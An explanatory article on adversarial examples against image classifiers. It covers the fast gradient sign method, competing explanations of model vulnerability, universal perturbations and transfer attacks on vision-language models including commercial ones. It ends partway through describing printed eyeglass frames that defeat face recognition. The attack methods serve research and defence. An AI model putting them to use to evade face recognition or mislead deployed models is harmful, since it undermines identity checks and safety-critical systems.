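# Adversarial examples and what they show about image classifiers, including the printed eyeglass frames

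## What an image classifier computes and what a perturbation tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, someone takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The model then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original. Some perturbations are visible. The early physical attacks listed in a taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, include a pair of printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems.

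People study these inputs partly for security, since cars and identity checks use image classifiers, and partly to understand the classifiers themselves. A trained network has millions of numerical settings but no list of the patterns it relies on. A perturbation that changes its answer is evidence about those patterns, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the classifier computes and is less obvious than it looks.

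### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In a colour image, each pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide them all by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

An image classifier is a function that takes in those numbers and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. In the simplest kind, the linear classifier, every class has one weight per pixel value, and its score is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A lecture in Stanford's computer vision course, Stanford's *Image Classification* (2025), works this through for a toy image of four pixels with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is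 1.1, so the cat score is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The second weight has a plain meaning: each step by which the second pixel brightens takes half a point off the cat score.

A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear function between the layers, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers can then respond to combinations of pixels, such as an edge or a patch of fur, whereas a linear classifier only adds up each pixel's separate contribution. The weights and constants of all the layers are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them using labelled pictures.

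The raw scores that come out of the last layer are the logits. They can be any size and can be negative. To turn them into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i* and $p_i$ its probability. The classifier's label is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

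The table shows an invented example with three classes. The left half gives the classifier's output for a picture of a cat, and the right half gives its output after a perturbation to that picture.

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| Ship | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

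The perturbation lowered the cat logit by 0.6 and raised the dog logit by 0.6, which changed the label from cat to dog. The ship logit did not change, but the ship probability rose slightly because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Logits are therefore often more useful than probabilities for seeing what a perturbation did.

### The loss and the input gradient

The loss is the single number that training uses to measure how wrong an answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. In the table, the loss rises from 0.42 to 0.91. For comparison, a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3.

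The input gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. It has one entry for each number in the image, so 3,072 for the small colour picture above. The sign of an entry shows whether the loss rises when that value is made slightly brighter (positive) or slightly darker (negative). Applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through the layers gives the whole list in one pass.

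For each wrong class, the rate at which the loss changes with the logit equals the class's probability. For the correct class, it equals the probability minus 1. In the cat picture, these rates are −0.34 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for ship. Suppose that brightening one pixel value by one step lowers the cat logit by 0.02 and raises the dog logit by 0.01. The loss then rises by about 0.34 × 0.02 + 0.24 × 0.01, or 0.009.

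These rates are reliable only close to the starting image. For the whole shift in the table, they give a predicted rise in loss of 0.35, but the actual rise is 0.50. An attack that relies on a single gradient therefore uses an approximation. Many attacks instead take a series of small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

Training changes a classifier's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker uses the same method to raise the loss, changing the picture while keeping the parameters fixed.

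### Three collections of pictures

Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that include cats, ships and trucks. The version of ImageNet that most classifiers train on has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

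The differences matter when comparing results. A ten-class digit classifier has nine possible wrong labels for each image, while a thousand-class photograph classifier has 999. An attacker can also change far more pixels in an ImageNet picture than in an image of a digit.

### How large a perturbation is

With no limit on the change, an attack would be trivial: replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. So researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they allow, and they state the norm, the measure of size, that goes with it. Write δ for the perturbation and δ₁, δ₂ and so on for the change to each pixel value. The two common norms are

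$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images, with each image as a point in a space that has one dimension per pixel value.

A common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which allows each value on the scale from 0 to 255 to move by up to 8 steps in either direction. Eight steps are about 3 per cent of the full range, a difference in shade that is hard to see in a busy photograph. In a colour pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 4, the red may range from 192 to 208 and the green from 112 to 128, but the blue only from 0 to 12, because no value can go below 0. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, so the attacker may change all of them at once.

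The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Switching a single value from fully off to fully on gives a size of 1 under both norms, so this change is about thirty times larger than the first in L-infinity but smaller in L2. A budget therefore means very little without its norm. An L2 budget also needs the size of the image, because the same shift of 8/255 has a larger L2 size when there are more pixels.

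Neither norm measures what people notice. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both, along with a count of the altered pixels, and acknowledged that no such metric captures human perception perfectly. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can be a huge change in both norms, yet almost nobody would notice it. A small enough change in either norm, however, is guaranteed to be invisible. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by a single step out of 255, too little for anyone to see.

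### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one wrong class in advance, computes the loss as if that class were correct, and changes the image to lower it. Targeted attacks are harder and usually more informative. ImageNet has many dog breeds among its classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one terrier to another, a mistake many people also make. A targeted attack can aim for a class that people would not confuse with a terrier, such as a school bus.

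The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on which wrong class is the target. Carlini and Wagner reported results for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest. They also pointed out that if a classifier is right only 80 per cent of the time, the easiest attack needs no change at all for the other 20 per cent of pictures. Counting those pictures as successful attacks would mistake the classifier's ordinary errors for effects of perturbation.

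Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. Some black-box attackers receive probabilities or logits and can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the scores change. Others receive only the final label and must search along the boundary between two classes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

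An attacker who lacks white-box access to a model can train a substitute, use white-box access to the substitute to compute a perturbation, and apply that perturbation to the target model. If it misleads the target too, the perturbation is said to transfer. Transfer is a practical concern. It also suggests that adversarial examples are not just quirks of individual networks, because such quirks would have no obvious reason to carry over from one network to another.

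White-box access represents the worst case in security testing, though it may be more than a real attacker would have. It is also the best available tool for studying classifiers, because researchers can examine a classifier's internal computation directly instead of inferring it from the outputs.

### What a changed answer establishes

If a perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's label for an image from "cat" to "dog", the classifier is sensitive to that perturbation on that image. Further evidence is needed to show that the classifier uses the perturbation's pattern, meaning that the pattern affects the labels it gives to unaltered photographs. Separate evidence is also needed to show that the pattern is predictive, meaning that in unaltered photographs it is associated more with one class than with the others.

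Being sensitive to something, using it and being able to predict from it are different, as everyday examples show. A car radio buzzes when a mobile phone beside it is about to ring, so it is sensitive to the phone's signal, but it doesn't receive programmes through that signal. A teacher who gives tidy handwriting better marks uses handwriting on every essay, whether or not tidy writers know more history. Open umbrellas in the street predict rain very well, but a forecaster who works from air pressure doesn't use them.

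Lecture notes from MIT show a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after faint noise is added. In the version that UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) uses for teaching, the network gives "pig" 91 per cent before the change and "airliner" 99 per cent after it. The noise is not random, according to the slide. The example demonstrates that the network is sensitive to this noise, but not whether anything similar occurs in ordinary photographs of airliners or whether the network uses it there.

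UMBC's course also gives an example of a model using a feature. Suppose every penguin in a training set stands on snow and every mallard swims on water. A model trained on this set labels a mallard standing on snow "penguin". The ordinary background decided the label, with no pixels altered. Snow is also predictive within the training set, and would be just as predictive there if the model had ignored it and relied on the beak.

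A classifier can even be sensitive to a pixel that predicts nothing and that it has never used on an ordinary image. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on MNIST, with black as 0. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, and the top left pixel is black in every training image. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so the weights for that pixel keep their random initial values (unless the designer adds a rule that shrinks unused weights). Brightening the pixel therefore shifts the logits by amounts that depend on those random values.

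Researchers disagree about whether real adversarial examples resemble the corner pixel or the snow. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that both kinds exist. Some perturbations add or remove patterns that do predict the class, though people do not rely on them. Others, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs", exploit irregular blind spots in one particular trained model. If that is right, an attack's success does not show which kind of perturbation it used.

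A feature can also predict the class well without a given model relying on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well a feature predicts the class and, separately, how "available" it is. Availability is the paper's term for whatever makes a model more likely to rely on a feature than its statistical value would justify. Predictive value alone did not explain which features the models relied on. Non-linear models favoured the available feature more than linear models did, and this bias grew with depth. Someone who finds a highly predictive pattern in a set of photographs therefore still has to check whether a given network relies on it.

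Each claim needs its own kind of test. To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, the experimenter has to vary the pattern across many otherwise ordinary pictures, as with the mallard on snow, and check whether the labels change with it. To test whether the pattern is predictive, the experimenter can check whether a person or another model, given only that pattern, labels new, unaltered images better than chance. This second test does not strictly require the attacked classifier. An attack limited to 8/255 cannot turn snow into open water, because that change moves many pixel values by far more than 8 steps. A classifier that withstands every such attack may therefore still label birds by the ground they stand on.

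## The first adversarial images and the linear explanation

The attacks that started the present literature date from 2013 and came from two groups with different concerns. In computer security, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, asked how well a malware detector would hold up against someone who edits files to get past it. Their simulated attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill until the input reaches a set distance from the original. It goes as far as this limit allows, instead of stopping at the first wrong answer, because a defender can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary between two classes by moving the threshold a little.

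Biggio and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples on either side, to tell 3s from 7s using 100 images. The attack could change the total grey level of an image of a 3 by up to 5,000, roughly equivalent to switching 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. The classifier labelled the altered image a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. When they added a term that rewarded resemblance to real 7s, the image became a visible blend of the two digits, but the classifier's score for 3 fell more slowly than it had without the term.

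The same method worked on PDF files, where the classifier counts keywords and the attacker may only add them, because removing objects can corrupt a file. With false alarms fixed at 0.5 per cent, the linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker with no access to the classifier's parameters did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files labelled with the target's outputs, an early case of transfer. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction. Adding the resemblance term provided a direction, and the attack then worked on the networks too.

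### The smallest change that works

The other group wanted to know what deep networks learn. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation δ that gives an image *x* a chosen wrong label *l*:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

Here *f* returns the classifier's label and *m* is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between black and full brightness. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so they minimised a weighted sum, $c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,l)$. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pulls the image towards the wrong label. They searched over the weight *c* for a solution that the network gave that label. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses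 the gradients from several past steps to estimate how the function curves.

Christian Szegedy and his colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. The networks included the well-known ImageNet classifier AlexNet and a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters, which had been trained without labels on YouTube images. For AlexNet, they showed randomly chosen photographs that the network all classified as "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065, or less than two steps out of 255.

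Their MNIST networks were small, and some were plain linear classifiers. On the networks with two hidden layers, an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger left the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. The size of the change was therefore not the main cause of the errors.

A stranger finding was that adversarial images made for one network also fooled others, which is called transfer. To test it, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained a network on one half, and computed the smallest perturbations that made it fail on every test image. They then gave the altered images to two other networks. The table shows how often each network was wrong.

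| Network tested | Smallest perturbations (about 0.06) | Enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different layer sizes, same half | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations had little effect on the network trained on none of the same images, raising its error from 2.1 to 5.9 per cent, because a minimal perturbation moves an image just past the first network's decision boundary and the second network's boundary is slightly different. Enlarging the same perturbations raised that error to 43 per cent. The two networks had therefore learned something in common from different images.

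Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested how a network can do well on a test set and still be wrong right next to almost every picture in it. The wrong answers might sit in "pockets" so rare that a test set never hits one, yet so widespread that there is one near every image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, later turned this analogy into a classifier that calls a number positive if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and negative otherwise. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, but it makes mistakes arbitrarily close to every number. They pointed out that nothing in the analogy explains why training would produce such a peculiar rule.

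Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. That is too large to guarantee that tiny perturbations are harmless, but it doesn't prove that they are harmful either, since the network may never come near the bound on a real image.

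### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the pockets were not needed to explain adversarial examples. In their view, networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, so many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

Take a linear score $w \cdot x$, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. A perturbation δ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the choice for one pixel does not restrict the others. The attacker therefore raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel then contributes ε|*w*ᵢ|, and the total is

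$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.007. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, each change raises the score by only 0.000007, but together they raise it by 150,528 × 0.000007, or about 1.05. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 388 × 0.000007, or 0.0027. The aligned perturbation has about 388 times the effect of the random one, although both have the same L-infinity size and would be equally hard to see. In the cat picture from the previous section, the cat logit led the dog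 logit by 1.0. If *w* stands for the dog weights minus the cat weights, the aligned perturbation would close that gap and the random one would barely change it.

A deep network has no single list of weights, but close to a given image its loss *J* is approximately linear in the pixels, with the input gradient playing the part of *w*. The same argument then gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

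Here θ stands for the network's parameters and *y* for the correct class. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts each pixel value by ε in that direction. This is the worst perturbation within the budget for a two-class linear classifier, but only an approximation of it for a deep network, which is why later attacks take repeated smaller steps.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and the perturbed version "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. The perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale matches the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

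Goodfellow and colleagues used larger budgets on whole test sets. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier was wrong on 99.9 per cent of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, was wrong on 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. With ε at 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional maxout network was wrong 87 per cent of the time. The MNIST changes are plainly visible, since they can shift a pixel by about 64 steps out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this budget on the grounds that each MNIST pixel means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily.

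The success of a one-step attack is some evidence for the linear view, but the same paper contains better evidence. As an image was moved steadily along the gradient sign direction, the logits changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of distances. If adversarial examples lay in tiny scattered pockets, the label would have kept changing. A network trained on digits with random noise of ±0.25 at every pixel still got 86.2 per cent of the adversarial examples wrong. The linear view predicts this failure, since random noise averages out against any fixed set of weights. Training on adversarial examples brought the error down to 17.9 per cent.

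The linear view also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation only has to point in roughly the same direction as the second model's gradient, and models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. If so, a simple linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with digits perturbed to fool the maxout network. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a learned prototype, the figure was 54.3 per cent. The researchers did not claim that linearity accounts for every shared mistake, and a later explanation, that different models learn the same features, does not need linearity.

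### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin thought the linear argument was incomplete, because adding pixels increases the score as well as how far an attacker can move it. Suppose all 150,528 inputs in the worked example are 0.5. If the signs of the weights have nothing to do with the picture, the unperturbed score will typically be about 0.2, and a shift of 1.05 is much larger than that. If all the weights are positive, the same number of inputs gives a score of about 75, and the shift is tiny by comparison.

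They checked this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many pixels. The linear classifier had the same error rate, 2.7 per cent, at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The test shows that more dimensions alone do not make a classifier easier to mislead, but it gives little evidence about images with more real detail, because enlarging an image mostly repeats its existing pixels.

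They also built two classes of image with no adversarial examples. Both have random noise in the left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker who follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, and by then the image belongs to the other class. A linear classifier can therefore be safe if it uses only a strong signal.

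*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. The common networks that replace negative numbers with zero are made up of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper describes a way to find exactly where a straight path through image space crosses from one piece to the next. Read strictly, the linear explanation requires an image and its fast gradient sign version to lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation, and it does rule out the strict reading. But if the pieces have similar slopes, a logit can still climb fairly steadily across many of them, roughly as it does in Goodfellow and colleagues' plots.

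### Thin data, tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel grids and hardly vary in some directions. A classifier's boundary can tilt in one of those directions until it nearly lies along the data, and ordinary images keep their labels because they don't vary enough in that direction to cross it. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of a right angle changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels, but it brings the boundary so close to the images that an attacker can push one across with a very small change.

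This account predicts that perturbations point in directions where ordinary pictures barely differ, which would explain why people see them as meaningless speckle. It also predicts that stronger regularisation, meaning a larger penalty on large weights during training, should make classifiers harder to fool, as it did in Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues' earlier figures are consistent with this. As the penalty rose on their linear MNIST classifiers, the distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but ordinary test error also rose, from 7.4 to 20 per cent. Neither result settles whether the account holds for deep networks.

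In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) similarly argued that the more dimensions the image space has beyond those the data occupy, the more directions lead away from the data. Training constrains the classifier very little in those regions.

### Errors that are close because there are errors

A third family of explanations requires only that the classifier makes some mistakes, not that its boundary is tilted or that it is unusually linear. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem simple enough to analyse fully. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones.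 An attack that could only move along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas even the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

These errors lay on the same surface as the data, so leaving that surface cannot fully explain adversarial examples on this problem. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where *p* is the model's accuracy on the inner sphere, *n* is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to about 0.10. Reducing errors to one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23. Their networks came close to the limit, so making them more robust would have required a far lower error rate.

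*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar results for boundaries of any shape and extends them to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. "Inevitable" is too strong for the spheres at least, because one of Gilmer and colleagues' networks, with a form suited to the problem and unlimited training data, reached a perfect solution. Photographs are also very different from data that fill spheres evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the geometric bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

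Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tried to take that step with real images. They added random noise to a picture and measured how often the classifier got it wrong. If the boundary near the picture is flat, the noise level σ and the error rate μ fix the L2 distance to the nearest error:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

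If a classifier gets 1 per cent of images wrong under noise of 0.1 per pixel value, the nearest error, an adversarial example, should be about 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. This is the same square-root effect as in the fast gradient sign calculation, because almost all of the length of random noise lies in directions that do not affect the classification.

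For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the nearest errors that a repeated-step attack could find were mostly at about the distance the formula predicted. The main exception was a network trained on attacked images, whose errors were farther away than predicted. In one example, noise of 0.08 made an ImageNet classifier label a panda image "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula put the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the prediction for one wrong class can badly overstate how safe an image is.

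This explanation has the best numerical support on real classifiers of those discussed here. It predicts that moving the decision boundary farther from the images, which makes attacks harder, should also reduce mistakes under noise. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy or attacked images improved resistance to both. But the explanation accounts for errors under attack by pointing to errors under noise, without explaining why a classifier would mistake a noisy panda for a poodle or why two networks trained on different pictures would make the same mistakes.

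### One pattern for many photographs

All the perturbations so far were computed for a particular image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change the label of most photographs. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current pattern already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest addition to the pattern that would change the label, adds it, and trims the result to stay within the size limit. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes enough of the labels.

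Using 10,000 ImageNet training images and changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255 (an L-infinity limit), they found patterns that changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, even a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30 per cent. The patterns also worked on other networks. The table's rows show the network they used to compute each pattern, and its columns show the network they tested it on.

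| Computed on | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 53.6% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

These figures count any change of label, including changes to images the network had already misclassified, but they are still far too high to be chance. On CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, a random perturbation with an L2 size of 2,000 changed about 10 per cent of labels, while a universal one of the same size changed 85 per cent.

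One pattern can only work on thousands of unrelated photographs if the boundaries near those photographs face in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by finding the shortest route to the boundary from each of many images, then computing the 100 directions that best summarised those routes. A random mixture of the 100 directions, again with an L2 size of 2,000, changed the labels of nearly 38 per cent of images they had not used to find the directions. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. It fits Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the starting image, but it fits boundary tilting equally well if the boundary leans in the same few directions everywhere.

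Most images in the GoogLeNet test also ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed that these labels simply take up large regions of image space. The pattern shows what the networks are sensitive to, but without a test on unaltered pictures, we can't tell whether they use it to recognize those classes.

### Transfer to vision-language models

Those networks are all roughly a decade old. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and some text and answer in words. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model uses that list and the text to write the answer. These models have no fixed set of classes, so a targeted attack typically tries to make the model respond as if it had received a different picture.

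Small perturbations still work on some of these models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted attacks on randomly paired images, which usually had little in common. On Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, the attack succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time at the larger perturbation budgets. FastVLM was less vulnerable, with rates starting at 26 per cent. On Phi-3.5-Vision the rate stayed at about 2 per cent whatever the budget. Phi could be unusually robust, but a rate that does not rise with the budget is a reason to suspect the attack. Biggio and colleagues' neural networks also looked robust until a better search succeeded against them.

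Transfer between models is less certain, and the figures depend heavily on the attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) mainly studies transfer among four models that match pictures with captions: ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. In one test of finding the right caption for a picture, its new attack scored 57 per cent in the ALBEF results, compared with 36 per cent for an older attack. In the results for the convolutional version of CLIP, the scores were 26 and 14 per cent. A low transfer rate in an older paper may therefore reflect a weak attack.

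Researchers now try the same approach on commercial systems whose parameters they cannot see. They compute the perturbation on an open encoder, often CLIP, and submit the altered image to the closed model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 among its targets. A 2025 paper cited in *SGHA-Attack* (2026) claims in its title a success rate of over 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Not every kind of attack succeeds this often. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that text attacks carried over between vision-language models in a family where earlier image attacks had failed to. It attributes the difference to image perturbations acting on a model's internal representation, which another model may not share.

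## Printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker edits a digital file and gives it directly to the classifier. A person who walks up to a camera has much less control, because lighting, distance, head angle and camera errors all affect the picture. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) asked whether an attack could still work when the attacker can change only what she wears.

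The researchers attacked face recognition systems, in which each class is a person the system has learned to recognise. In this field, an untargeted attack is called dodging and a targeted attack is called impersonation. The attacker in the study has white-box access to the network, but she arrives after training has finished, so she cannot add mislabelled photographs to the training set.

People had already hidden from face recognition in cruder ways. One designer created make-up and hairstyles that confuse face detectors, and another team built glasses that shine near-infrared light into the camera. Sharif and colleagues judged both too conspicuous. They wanted a disguise that a guard would overlook and that would let the wearer blame the system if it failed to recognise her.

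### Why invisible noise fails outside the computer

They first tested a standard attack, run entirely on a computer, that could change any pixel on the face. The target network had 39 layers, and its makers had trained it on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. They tried the attack on three photographs of each of 20 celebrities, and it succeeded every time for both dodging and impersonation. It changed the face's pixels by an average of 1.7 steps out of 255, probably too little for anyone to see.

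Nobody can repaint a living face as precisely as this attack requires, and even printing the pattern on paper would probably spoil it. When the researchers printed perturbations and scanned them back in, the average pixel was off by 22.9 steps, more than 13 times the change the attack relied on.

That comparison is persuasive but not conclusive. Random errors mostly cancel out, as in the previous section, so faint patterns can survive larger random errors, and some do. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Generative Nets* that another team misled networks with printed pictures whose perturbations nobody could see.

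The printing errors were probably not all random, though. Their standard deviation was 38.22, well above their mean, so some pixels were very far from the intended colour, as one would expect if the printer could not make certain colours. Such errors erase part of a pattern instead of just adding noise. The other team had also printed the whole picture, which a person facing a camera cannot do.

### A small area and a large change

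Sharif and colleagues therefore stopped trying to make the perturbation invisible and confined it to a pair of thick-rimmed eyeglass frames, which are an ordinary thing to see on a face. They printed the front of the frames on glossy paper, cut it out and stuck it to a real pair. Each print cost about 22 US cents.

In the network's 224 by 224 pixel input pictures, the frames cover about 6.5 per cent of the area, or roughly 3,260 of 50,176 pixels. The attack can change these pixels by any amount but cannot change the rest, so neither of the usual norms describes this limit well. A perturbation on the frames can have an L-infinity size close to 1, the maximum, while more than 93 per cent of the picture stays unchanged.

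The linear argument from the previous section roughly explains why such a small area can be enough. Suppose the face fills the picture, the network is equally sensitive everywhere, and a shift of 1.7 steps at every pixel is enough to change the label. Frames covering 6.5 per cent of the picture would then need a shift about 15 times as large, or 26 steps. A real network is not equally sensitive everywhere, but the attacker can shift pixel values in the frames by up to 255 steps, far more than this estimate requires. She can therefore accept a weaker pattern in exchange for colours that survive printing and photography.

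### What the pattern has to achieve

The calculation starts with frames in one flat colour, such as yellow, drawn onto photographs of the wearer. Gradient descent then adjusts the colours in up to 300 small steps. For impersonation, the aim is to find the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

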